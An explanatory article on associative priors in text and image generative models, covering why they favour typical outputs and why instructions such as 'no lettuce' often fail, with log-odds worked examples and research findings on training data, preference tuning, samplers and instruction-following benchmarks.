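# Why generative models fall back on typical associations, and why instructions often fail to override them

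## What is an associative prior, and what does overriding it mean?

Generative models are programs that produce text or pictures in response to a written request, called a prompt. They learn from very large collections of text and images, including which things usually go together. An associative prior, or prior for short, is the probability that a trained model gives to a word, object or attribute because it normally accompanies the concept in the prompt, before anyone adds an instruction to the contrary. Priors are usually useful, but they cause trouble when a user asks for an unusual version of something.

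If a user asks for a burger without mentioning toppings, the model has to choose them, and lettuce and tomato are reasonable guesses. A second user might ask for a burger without lettuce, and a third for one with a fried egg on top. These requests are specific, but the model still associates burgers with their usual toppings, so it may include lettuce in the second burger and leave the egg off the third.

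The polling company YouGov (2021) asked 9,394 American adults what they typically put on a burger. Cheese came first at 67% and lettuce second at 62%. Tomatoes and ketchup each got 58% and onions 53%, while only 9% named eggs and 8% hot sauce. These figures describe people's habits, which a general-purpose model need not share. The link is much tighter in a model that learns only from burgers. Tac, Gardner and Kuhl (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence creates delicious, sustainable, and nutritious burgers*, trained a small model on 2,216 recipes that used 146 ingredients. Onion, beef and bun each appeared in more than half of the recipes. For every ingredient, the model's probability of including it was within one percentage point of its frequency in the recipes. Yet the model had to produce 7.3 million recipes on average before one matched a Big Mac, even though a Big Mac's ingredients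 are common. A prior for a single attribute can thus be high while the probability of any particular complete burger is tiny.

### From a prompt to an output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. To turn the logits into probabilities, the program raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. It can first divide the logits by a setting called temperature, and a high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The program then draws one token according to these probabilities, or takes the most likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. In a recipe, for example, every ingredient already written changes the probabilities for the next one.

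Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks made of stacked layers. Each token position has a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which the layers update one after another. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, which is how the word "without" at the top of a prompt can affect an ingredient list further down. The feed-forward part transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both add their results to the residual stream, and after the last layer a final matrix converts the stream into logits. Because every layer adds to the same running total, researchers can apply that matrix after an earlier layer to see which token has the highest logit at that point. Rana (2026) uses this technique, the logit lens, on a 28-layer model in *Semantic Gravity Wells*.

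Training has two stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its calculations, until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. Pretraining treats a sentence asking for no lettuce like any other text. In post-training, developers adjust the same weights further to train the model to follow instructions and give responses that people prefer. The model has no separate module that compares the finished recipe with the request, though a developer can build one around it.

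Most leading text-to-image systems are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an open diffusion model with 3 billion parameters (weights). A text encoder, itself a language model, turns the caption into vectors. The image network uses these vectors at every step to compute how the noisy picture should change, which it learned to do from many millions of captioned images. Samplers commonly run the network both with and without the caption and exaggerate the difference, a method called classifier-free guidance. More guidance makes the picture match the caption more closely, but too much often produces over-saturated or unnatural images, as *Mitigating the Problem of Strong Priors in LMs with Context Extrapolation* (Douglas, Draguns and Gavenčiak, 2024) notes.

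The prompt "a burger" leaves almost everything about the picture unspecified, and the noise and the learned weights determine the rest. Sometimes a language model expands the prompt before the image model draws anything. Zeng and colleagues found that training on long captions weakened their models on short prompts, and they reduced the problem by adding this step. If the expanded prompt mentions lettuce, the image model is following its prompt when it draws lettuce, even though the user never typed the word. An image model has no single internal number for the probability of lettuce. To estimate it, one can generate many burgers from different noise and count how many have lettuce.

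### Priors, defaults and interference

Researchers measure a prior by removing the contrary instruction and seeing what the model favours without it. Rana, who studies forbidden words, computes a word's probability before forbidding it. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, gives familiar words a temporary new meaning and measures the prior with a prompt that omits that meaning. In the burger example, the prior for lettuce is the probability of lettuce given only "a burger".

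A default is the output a model produces when the prompt leaves an attribute open. The prior is a probability, so any one output can differ from what the prior favors. For example, a topping with a prior of 0.90 is still missing from one burger in ten.

A model overrides a prior when it produces what the instruction asks for even though the prior favours something else. A model that leaves pineapple off a burger on request has overridden very little, since pineapple was unlikely to be there anyway. A test full of such exclusions would give high scores but barely measure overriding.

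Douglas and colleagues call a prior strong when the model's output probabilities stay nearly the same whether or not the instruction is in the prompt. This is different from having a high probability, since lettuce at 0.99 would not count as a strong prior if the words "no lettuce" reliably removed it. Measuring a prior's strength therefore requires comparing the model's output probabilities with and without the instruction.

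If someone asks a model for a burger and says nothing else, adding lettuce is a sensible default. One can object to defaults for other reasons, such as every burger from a given model looking the same, but the model hasn't broken an instruction. If the person asked for no lettuce, adding it is a failure to follow an explicit instruction. Douglas and colleagues give an example from GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model. They asked it for all the numbers up to 30 except multiples of 13, and it left out 13 but included 26. The exclusion evidently had some effect, since ordinary counting would include both numbers.

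Interference is a measurable pull from the prior that may remain even when the final answer is correct. For example, a model may correctly leave the lettuce off a burger, but by a smaller margin than it would have without the prior. Interference is also present in many failures, where the pull was large enough to decide the outcome. Wang points out that ordinary accuracy scores can miss it entirely, because they count an answer as correct whether its margin is narrow or wide. Wang's prompts define "doctor" as "forest", for instance, and measure how far "forest" stays ahead of "hospital", compared with a prompt in which a word with weak associations replaces "doctor". When the margin is narrow, anything else in the prompt that favours the familiar answer can more easily make the model give that answer instead.

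### Adding up log-odds

Why might the same instruction work against one association and fail against another? The simplest formal answer uses log-odds. If lettuce has probability p, its odds are p/(1−p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Log-odds of zero mean an even chance, and positive values mean that lettuce is more likely than not. The picture is then a single sum:

log-odds after the instruction = prior log-odds + effect of the instruction

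The effect is negative for an exclusion and positive for a request to add something. This sum has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds of a hypothesis by how many times more likely the evidence is under that hypothesis than under the alternative; taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) uses this sum to predict how a language model's answers change as examples of a new behaviour accumulate in the prompt, and as experimenters alter its internal activations. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, the predictions correlated at 0.98 with the observed probabilities on held-out data. This is good support for the additive form, but the tests differed from the burger order. They mostly used yes-or-no questions, the predictions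 were fitted to averaged behaviour, and the prompts contained up to 128 examples, whereas the burger customer gives one instruction.

Suppose "no lettuce" is worth −3. This figure and the priors in the table are invented, except the first prior, which is set to the share of Americans who told YouGov they typically use lettuce.

| Prior probability of lettuce | Prior log-odds | Log-odds after the instruction | Probability after the instruction |
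|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.49 | −2.51 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | −0.80 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.60 | 0.83 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 3.91 | 0.98 |

In every row, the instruction divides the odds of lettuce by about 20. With a prior of 0.90, this makes lettuce less likely than not, but with a prior of 0.99, lettuce still appears on about five burgers in six. If the program always takes the likelier option, the instruction always works at 0.90 and never works at 0.99. The difference between the two priors is hard to notice until someone asks for an exception, because both models put lettuce on nearly every burger.

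The same arithmetic applies to requests for unusual toppings. An instruction worth +3 raises the probability of a fried egg from 0.09, its share in the YouGov poll, to about 0.67. If the model starts at 0.01, the same instruction raises it only to 0.17.

Interference also fits this account. If the exclusion is twice as strong, at −6, the probability of lettuce falls to about 0.02 from a prior of 0.90 and to about 0.20 from a prior of 0.99. A program that picks the likelier option then leaves the lettuce off in both cases, so an accuracy test would not distinguish them, even though the log-odds margins differ widely, at 3.8 and 1.4.

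For two competing tokens, we can read the sum directly from the logits, because at a temperature of 1 the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Douglas and colleagues report one such case in GPT-2, an early, small model. After the alphabet from A to G, the logit for H is 5.7 higher than the logit for I. When the prompt begins with a request for the alphabet except H, that lead shrinks to 3.0. The instruction lowered H's lead by 2.7, but H remained far ahead. Counting only these two letters, the probability of H fell from 99.7% to 95.3%. Someone who saw only the output might wrongly conclude that the model had ignored the instruction.

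All of this is an idealisation, partly because it treats the lettuce as a single decision. A written recipe could mention lettuce in the ingredient list, the assembly steps or the serving suggestion. If the chance were 0.10 at each place (an invented figure) and the places were independent, lettuce would appear in about 27% of recipes.

A more serious difficulty is that an instruction's effect varies from prompt to prompt. Rana asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, for one-word answers while forbidding the obvious word. Among prompts where that word had a high prior, its average probability fell from 0.93 to 0.22 when the model complied, but only from 0.94 to 0.86 when it did not. Converted to log-odds, which is rough for averages, the instruction lowered the word's log-odds by about 3.9 in the first group and 0.9 in the second. Some of this gap arises because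 Rana grouped the prompts by whether the model produced the forbidden word. Even so, nearly identical wording had very different effects on prompts that started from almost the same prior. Violations did become more frequent as the prior rose, as the additive picture predicts, but the prior left much of the variation between prompts unexplained.

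## Why do models produce the typical version of a concept?

In the burger table above, the same instruction overrode a prior of 0.90 but not one of 0.99. Training data can create a prior of 0.99 if nearly every burger in it has lettuce. Post-training and the sampler, the part of the program that generates the output, can also raise a prior from 0.90 to 0.99 without any further evidence about burgers.

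### Frequency in the training data

Image models from 2022 could usually draw an astronaut riding a horse, but when asked for a horse riding an astronaut, they tended to put the astronaut on top. The obvious explanation is that the training data contained many riders on horses and almost no horses on riders. Lovering and Pavlick (2023), in *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance*, tested this on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which they chose because its training data, code and weights are public.

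They ran a parser over about 1.3 billion captions and counted combinations of subject, verb and object, such as dog-chase-ball. They picked 769 combinations that an artist could draw, wrote a prompt for each ("A photograph of a dog chasing a ball") and generated one image per prompt. Five people rated how well each image matched its prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then regressed the ratings on how often the combination appeared, how often it appeared with subject and object swapped, and how often each word appeared as a subject or an object in other captions.

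Among combinations whose reverse never appeared in the data, those that appeared more often had higher ratings, by 0.31 for each tenfold increase in occurrences. Above 100 occurrences, 18 of 26 prompts produced images that raters accepted on average.

For reversed prompts, images were poor when the captions contained only the opposite order, with a median rating of 0.25, against 0.75 when they contained only the requested order. The researchers were surprised that the frequency of the opposite order made no clear difference. The roles of the individual words mattered more. A ball, for example, is usually the thing being chased, and the more often a word appeared as the object in other captions, the worse the model did when a prompt made it the subject.

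When the captions contained both orders, each tenfold increase in the frequency of the reverse order lowered the ratings of prompts in the more common order by 0.40. For prompts in the rarer order, such as a horse riding an astronaut, the estimate was only 0.11 and could have been chance. The paper's abstract presents the harm from a common reverse order as a general finding, but in their discussion Lovering and Pavlick write that they found no strong evidence that models fail to draw the horse as the rider because astronauts on horses are common.

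The study covers only one model, and whatever makes a relation common in captions could also make it easy to draw. For example, dogs chase balls, and photographers can take pictures of them doing it. The study is also dated. According to a later note on Lovering and Pavlick's page about it, reinforcement learning has apparently helped newer models with such prompts, but the same problem is expected to persist in subtler forms.

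### What captions and photographs leave out

Caption counts are a rough measure of what a model has learned from. The parser found a subject, verb and object in only a tenth of the captions, and many of the others were fragments like "Suki Round Coffee Table". Lovering and Pavlick checked 100 captions that the parser had accepted and judged that it should have rejected 36.

People seldom mention what they expect a reader to assume, so even a perfect parser would miss it. Someone who posts a photo of an ordinary burger will probably write "burger" without listing the bun and the lettuce. These omissions make ordinary facts look rarer in text than they are. But the lettuce is still visible in the photo, so an image model trained on captioned photos can learn to connect it with the word "burger". Counting how often captions mention "lettuce" would not reveal that connection.

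People usually caption a picture of a burger "burger" whether or not it has lettuce. Captions that mention something missing are therefore probably rare, so a model would have few examples of how "without lettuce" should change a picture. This is an inference from how people write, since Lovering and Pavlick did not count exclusions.

Photographs are not a fair sample of the world either. Advertisers usually set watches to about ten past ten, and food photographers like the toppings to show. In *MineTheGap*, Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues (2025) asked three image models for "A photo of a nurse" and got mostly women from all of them. Most real nurses are women too. But nearly all of Stable Diffusion 2.1's nurses were also in black and white, and FLUX.1 Schnell's often wore masks. The black-and-white default must come from the pictures or some other part of the training, because it doesn't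 match how nurses look.

### Post-training and the preference for familiar text

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. In the next stage, preference tuning, people compare responses, and developers train the model to produce responses like the preferred ones, with a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common way to do this. Post-trained models often give more repetitive answers than their base models, a narrowing that researchers call mode collapse.

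In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute part of this narrowing to the raters who compare model responses. Psychologists have found that people tend to prefer things that are familiar and easy to process. If raters share this preference, they will pick the more conventional of two equally good responses, and training on their choices will make the model more conventional. Zhang and colleagues call this preference typicality bias.

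A short derivation shows how the bias narrows a model's output. Let p(y) be the base model's probability of giving response y to some prompt, and suppose that raters score responses like this:

score(y) = quality(y) + α log p(y)

The number α measures how much raters favour typical text. Preference tuning looks for new probabilities q(y) that give the highest average score minus a penalty. The penalty is a number β times the average of log(q(y)/p(y)), which measures how far the model has moved. At the best solution, shifting a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the total, so score(y) − β log(q(y)/p(y)) must be equal for all responses. Rearranging this gives

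q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(score(y)/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". Putting in the formula for the score gives

q(y) ∝ p(y)^γ × exp(quality(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If several responses are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power γ affects their relative probabilities. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which widens the gaps between those probabilities.

Suppose a base model describes a classic burger with probability 0.6, a bacon burger with probability 0.3 and a fried-egg burger with probability 0.1, and that raters consider all three equally good. If α equals β, then γ is 2, so the probabilities are squared. This gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing by their sum, 0.46, gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The fried-egg burger falls from one response in ten to about one in fifty, even though raters consider it as good as the others.

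Typicality bias can make an instruction such as "no lettuce" more or less reliable, because the power applies to the base model's probabilities for the whole prompt, including the instruction. In the earlier table, the instruction left lettuce at 0.31 when its prior was 0.90 and at 0.83 when its prior was 0.99. With γ at 2, the 0.31 falls to 0.17, but the 0.83 rises to 0.96. Raters presumably also give a higher quality score to a burger that follows the request, and a large enough difference in quality would outweigh the bias. The theory therefore explains defaults better than it explains broken instructions.

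To test whether raters have this bias, Zhang and colleagues compared 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The two responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to give the higher helpfulness rating to the response that a base model assigned a higher probability. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

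This is good evidence of a preference for typical text, but we can't use it to calculate γ for any real model. γ depends on β, which developers choose, and the estimates use log-probability per token, whereas the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole response. The more typical responses may also have been clearer or better organised, in which case the raters had a good reason to prefer them.

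Zhang and colleagues also measured the diversity of poems at successive stages of training Tulu 3, an open model whose developers released intermediate versions. They turned each poem into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted the average similarity between poems from 100%. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO, the preference-tuning stage. Preference tuning nearly halved the remaining diversity, as the theory predicts. But the larger drop came during supervised fine-tuning, before the model had trained on any comparisons, so typicality bias in those comparisons cannot explain it.

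Other researchers attribute the loss of diversity differently. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports Liu's finding that supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning had no built-in tendency to narrow outputs, and some models' outputs became more varied than their target data. The effect depended on the model and the dataset, so the Tulu result may not hold for other models.

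### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Verbalized Sampling, is to ask the model for several responses and their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. They reason that a model giving its most typical answer will return the most typical joke when asked for one, but a varied set when asked for a distribution. In creative writing, the method raised measured diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its level under an ordinary request. When they asked one model to continue a story from "Without a goodbye", the ordinary request produced three stories in which a woman named Elara vanished and left her side of the bed cold. With Verbalized Sampling, the openings included an email from a friend, a dying star and a DJ who collapsed behind his turntables.

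In Verbalized Sampling, the probabilities may matter less than asking for several answers. Human raters scored the diversity of pairs of jokes from 1 to 4. The average was 1.83 for ordinary requests, 2.93 for a plain request for five jokes, and 3.01 for Verbalized Sampling. For poems, Verbalized Sampling had a larger advantage over the plain request, at 2.39 against 2.07. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that the method did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the valid answers with the plain request and 87.2% with Verbalized Sampling.

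Even so, both kinds of request produce responses that an ordinary request rarely does, so preference tuning has made the alternatives less likely without removing them. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) reached a similar conclusion without changing the prompt. Its sample of about 1.1 million poems from 16 open models was often repetitive for common forms and subjects, but was large enough to include novel poems.

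### Do different models share the same defaults?

Models from different companies might share the same default, so switching models may not help a user who dislikes it. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied more than 70 language models and report 25 in detail. They collected 50 responses from every model to each of 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a single model's responses to a request was above 0.8, where 1 means identical embeddings. Responses from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. For instance, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing an iPhone case. Asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

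Jiang and colleagues compared these similarity scores with scores for pairs of responses to unrelated prompts. A better baseline is pairs that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used this baseline and found that between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. Ordinary pairs of responses to the same prompt did so two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much of the raw similarity comes from answering the same question in the same style.

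When Schaeffer and colleagues reanalyzed 2,150 responses that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them, they still found time compared to a river in 90.2% of them. The comparison also appeared in 80.5% of responses from 15 more recent models. But "time" was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, and nobody had collected a matching set of human answers. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be overusing a familiar metaphor or reproducing human habits fairly accurately.

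Some shared defaults are harder to attribute to human habit. In *CreativityNeuro* (2026), six models took a test in which they had to list words as unrelated to each other as possible. On average, a model's ten most frequent words made up about a quarter of its output, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most frequent in all three model families. Jiang and colleagues mention shared training data and text generated by other models as possible reasons for such overlap, but tested neither.

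### How the sampler narrows the output

Temperature does the same arithmetic as typicality bias, because dividing the logits by a temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T, apart from the rescaling. A temperature of 0.5 therefore squares the probabilities. If post-training has already squared them, the two powers multiply:

| | Classic | Bacon | Fried egg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
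| After post-training with γ = 2 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| The same model at temperature 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.06 | under 0.001 |

For a single choice like this, a temperature of 2 would exactly undo the effect of post-training. But real samplers apply temperature to each token separately, and at high temperatures unlikely tokens accumulate until the text stops making sense. Many samplers also use top-p, which keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a total probability such as 0.9. With the base model's probabilities, a top-p of 0.9 would exclude the egg burger.

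Low temperature cannot explain the repetition that Jiang and colleagues found, because they used a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They did set top-p to 0.9, which cut off the least likely tokens. When they switched to a sampler designed to increase diversity, 61.2% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues object that this sampler had never been shown to increase diversity, so its failure is weak evidence about other ways of sampling or prompting.

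Image models have their own way of concentrating output in classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the caption's effect on the noise that the network predicts at each step:

guided prediction = prediction without caption + w × (prediction with caption − prediction without caption)

When w is 1, this is the prediction with the caption. The sampler produces images roughly in proportion to p(image) × p(caption | image)^w, so guidance raises the probability of the caption given the image to the power w.

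Two burger pictures might be equally common overall, while the caption "a burger" has probability 0.8 for a textbook burger and 0.4 for an odd one (both numbers are invented). Without extra guidance, the textbook picture is twice as likely. With the guidance scale w at 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, it is about 180 times as likely. Unlike low temperature, guidance strengthens features that distinguish burgers from other pictures, like lettuce on a patty, more than features that are common everywhere, like a table.

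Cohen and colleagues tested the effect directly by generating sets of 15 images for 45 prompts at different guidance settings, always starting from the same random noise. They compared the images with a language model's list of different ways to interpret each prompt. In all three Stable Diffusion models they used, stronger guidance produced images that covered these interpretations less well. The list is only a stand-in for what people would expect, but it was the same at every setting, so it can't account for the trend.

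### Generating with almost no topic

All these examples give the model a concept to work with. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) examines what models write without one. The researchers gave 16 open models one of 36 nearly empty prompts, such as "Actually," or a single full stop, and left out the markers that normally indicate a conversation. They collected 256,000 samples at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, and had another language model label the topics.

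The output covered a wide range of topics, but each model family favoured different ones. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1% of samples and mathematics in 24.6%. Meta's Llama models leaned towards literature, at 9.1%. The DeepSeek models wrote about religion in 4.6% of samples, against less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS, and the Qwen models often produced multiple-choice exam questions. The difficulty of the material also varied by family. Together AI's *What do LLMs think when you don't tell them what to think about?* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports that 68.2% of GPT-OSS's mathematics and programming counted as advanced or expert level.

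These differences complicate the idea of a hivemind, because models that all compare time to a river when prompted about it can still produce very different text when given no topic. Leaving out the conversation markers doesn't undo post-training, which has already changed the weights, so Together AI goes too far in describing the samples as a glimpse of what a model has learned before alignment and prompting take over. GPT-OSS's tendency to produce mathematics could come from its pretraining data, from later training on reasoning problems, or from both. The researchers suspect that Qwen's exam questions reflect exam material in its training data, but they did not test this.

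### Which causes have researchers tested by intervention?

The evidence is most direct for the sampler. Cohen and colleagues changed the guidance while keeping the prompts and starting noise fixed, so the loss of variety in those models came from the guidance. The effect of temperature on a single token can be derived from the formula without an experiment.

The evidence that post-training causes this is incomplete. Comparing versions of Tulu 3 before and after each stage shows that the stages reduced diversity in that model, but each stage changed many things at once, so the comparison can't isolate which change was responsible. The case for typicality bias rests on a correlation in existing ratings and a derivation. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on preference data that differ only in how strongly they favour typical text. The success of Verbalized Sampling doesn't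 prove that typicality bias is the cause, because asking for several answers could restore variety regardless of what reduced it.

The evidence for the role of training data is correlational. Lovering and Pavlick related counts to ratings in a finished model. A stronger test would make some relations rarer or more common in the data and retrain the model. Nobody has run a comparable test of why different companies' models share defaults, and the explanations for why each model family returns to certain topics are still guesses.

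## Which written instructions fail when they conflict with a strong prior?

When a user asks a model for a burger without lettuce and gets lettuce anyway, a strong prior is only one possible cause. The request may have been ambiguous, the model may have been unable to carry it out, or its developers may have trained it not to comply. How easily researchers can rule out these other causes depends on the task they give the model.

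### Tasks with one correct but improbable answer

A coded message has a single correct decoding, even if that decoding is an odd sentence. In the rot-13 cipher, each letter stands for the one 13 places away in the alphabet, so "stay" becomes "fgnl". In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) encoded 100 ordinary sentences from a news service in rot-13 and asked GPT-4 to decode them. They also encoded versions of those sentences in which they had replaced some words with unlikely ones and then shuffled the word order. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly but only 13% of the shuffled ones.

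Its mistakes often turned an odd sentence into a familiar one. In another test, the researchers replaced one word in each ordinary sentence with an unlikely, similarly spelled one. One message was a question about whether some people were building a bridge "of their owl", and GPT-4 decoded "owl" as "own". Both models produced the familiar sentence more often than the correct one.

McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule, which also underlies the sum of log-odds above. The coded message is evidence about the answer, while the prior favours familiar sentences. If a model could decode perfectly, the evidence would rule out "own" and the prior would make no difference. GPT-4 decodes imperfectly, so "own" remains possible, and the model can choose it because its prior probability is much higher.

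On this account, the prior should matter more when a model is worse at the task, because the model can extract less from the message. Rot-10 works like rot-13 but is rarer online, and GPT-4 was much worse at it. Correcting one of its rot-10 answers took 68.4 single-character changes on average, against 3.4 for rot-13. Some of the answers were famous quotations, such as the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech, which GPT-4 produced for a sentence about a professor who had founded a newspaper. Lack of ability and the prior can therefore both explain these errors.

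Still, lack of ability can't explain everything. Rot-13 shifts each letter 13 places in a 26-letter alphabet, so encoding and decoding are the same operation. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly and encoded only 21%. Decoding produces English, which is a more probable output than the gibberish produced by encoding. The inputs differ too, but in most of the study's tasks, input probability had less effect than output probability.

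Counting showed the same pattern. GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters but also answered 30 when there were 29, a number that is much less common in text. Larger numbers tend to be rarer and harder to count to, so the researchers also compared common numbers with their close neighbours. The models were much more accurate when the right answer was at least twice as common as the numbers around it.

These results are dated, since GPT-4 is an old model and the main tests used plain prompts without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers claimed only that improbable answers are harder for language models, not impossible. A follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. o1-preview often did better than the older models, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from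 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

Clearer instructions may also help. The automatically generated instructions in *Strategy-Induct* (2026) improved accuracy more on uncommon ciphers than on common ones. The paper suggests this is because they spell out what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet. If so, some of the original failures came from a poor grasp of the procedure.

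### Instructions that reverse trained conventions

The example answers that developers use in supervised fine-tuning are usually correct, well spelled and neatly formatted. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of instructions that reverse these conventions. It has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, divided into eight types. The table gives the English scores, out of 100, of the models with the highest and lowest overall results. These are o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, at its high setting, and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a smaller open model.

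| Instruction type | Typical prompt | o3 | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | A multiple-choice question with no correct option | 57 | 27 |
| Intentional textual flaws | An answer with a set number of typos in each sentence | 88 | 14 |
| Code without comments | Working code with no explanatory notes | 83 | 76 |
| Counter-conventional formatting | Ten pieces of advice with no list or paragraph breaks | 68 | 16 |
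| Deliberately incorrect answers | Ten easy questions, of which only five may be answered correctly | 79 | 14 |
| Instructional induction | A question that looks like a textbook problem but has a trivial answer | 71 | 38 |
| Mid-turn modification | A request that the user withdraws and replaces in the same message | 85 | 40 |
| Counterfactual answering | A question to answer only from a passage that contains a false statement | 82 | 46 |

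Another language model scores each answer against a rubric. Choosing the most accurate judge for each type of instruction and refining the judging prompts raised the judges' agreement with human experts from 88% to 98%. Overall, o3 scored 75.7 in English and 76.5 in Chinese, while Qwen3-30B scored 30.4 and 31.4. All the models date from 2025, so these scores don't describe the best current ones.

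Some models that follow conventional instructions well did poorly on the reversed ones. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, a larger model from the same family, ranked fifth on IFEval, a benchmark of conventional instructions, but outside the top ten on the reversed instructions.

One prompt gave a car's weight as 1,500 kilograms, along with its speed, tyre diameter and other figures, then asked for the car's weight. Claude 4 Opus, an Anthropic model, set up equations of motion and answered about 91 kilograms. This failure is especially hard to blame on anything but a prior, because the question was clear and copying a number from the prompt is easy. The most likely cause is that the prompt resembles a physics exercise, in which the solver normally has to calculate the answer.

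The question-correction prompts are less convincing because they don't instruct the model to override anything. In one of them, two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the user asks for their total over 20 days. The answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519. The correct response on the benchmark is to point out the mistake, but the prompt has no instructions for when every option is wrong. On a similar question about the weight of a cup, Claude 4 Opus handled the flaw poorly by choosing 45 grams, but it had already calculated the correct answer, 75 grams, and noted that this wasn't an option.

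Some of the other errors come from a lack of ability. Claude 4 Opus was asked for one typo in the first sentence, two in the second and three in the third, but it put four in the third. A prior favouring correct spelling would produce too few typos, so the extra one looks like a counting mistake.

Some models may score low on requests for wrong answers because their developers deliberately trained them to answer truthfully even when a user asks for false answers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, scored 33 in English and 14 in Chinese on these requests, but 85 and 78 on requests for code without comments. Claude 4 Opus scored 90 and 97 on the same requests for wrong answers. OpenAI may have trained its model to be truthful in this way, or the model may have been worse at planning which questions to miss. The scores are consistent with either explanation.

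To test ability more generally, Zhang, Lei and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each question from five models and kept the best one. Four of the models then scored close to 90 or above, which suggests that they could often produce a compliant answer but usually didn't. However, the judge had 32 chances per question to wrongly pass a bad answer. If it did so at random 2% of the time, a model that never complied would still pass about 48% of the questions.

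The benchmark also doesn't measure what each model would have done without the unusual instruction, so a high score on one type of instruction doesn't necessarily mean the model overrode a strong prior.

### Habits of formatting and style

Two of the eight types concern style more than content. Developers often teach models to divide advice into lists or paragraphs and to explain their code in comments.

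For weaker models, writing code without comments was among the easiest instructions to follow, while writing text without line breaks was among the hardest. Qwen3-30B scored 76 on the first and 16 on the second. DeepSeek-V3.1, from a different company, scored 72 and 30. Leaving out line breaks takes no special skill, so lack of ability probably doesn't explain the gap.

The number of opportunities to break an instruction can't by itself explain why comments were easier to suppress. Code has many places for a comment, just as a long answer has many places to break a formatting instruction and a recipe has several places to mention lettuce. Perhaps users ask for uncommented code more often, and developers include more of those requests in training. The researchers didn't test this.

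At least one of the formatting failures is due to an ambiguous instruction. The researchers told Claude 4 Opus to describe how to plan a week's trip, but not in "a list or segmented form". It wrote continuous prose divided into paragraphs, which they counted as a failure. Many people would take "segmented" to mean headings or bullet points and accept the answer. Another prompt in the benchmark rules out multiple paragraphs as well as lists, so a paragraph break would clearly violate it.

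### A user's definition against the model's own

An instruction may also redefine a word that the model has learned to use differently. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) gives the example of the message "you are awful at this", which might count as toxic in an online game because it insults another player, but might not count under a definition of hate speech because it doesn't target a protected group.

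*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tests how nine models label messages from five datasets, which cover social media, games, news comments and forums. Each model labelled 1,000 messages from each dataset. The first prompt only named the concept, such as "toxic" or "offensive". Later prompts added the dataset's own definition, labelled examples or both. The paper's "rescue rate", the share of initial errors that a new prompt corrected, was 34.8% overall and ranged from 27.8% for Qwen-2.5-72B to 44.2% for Mistral-Small-24B.

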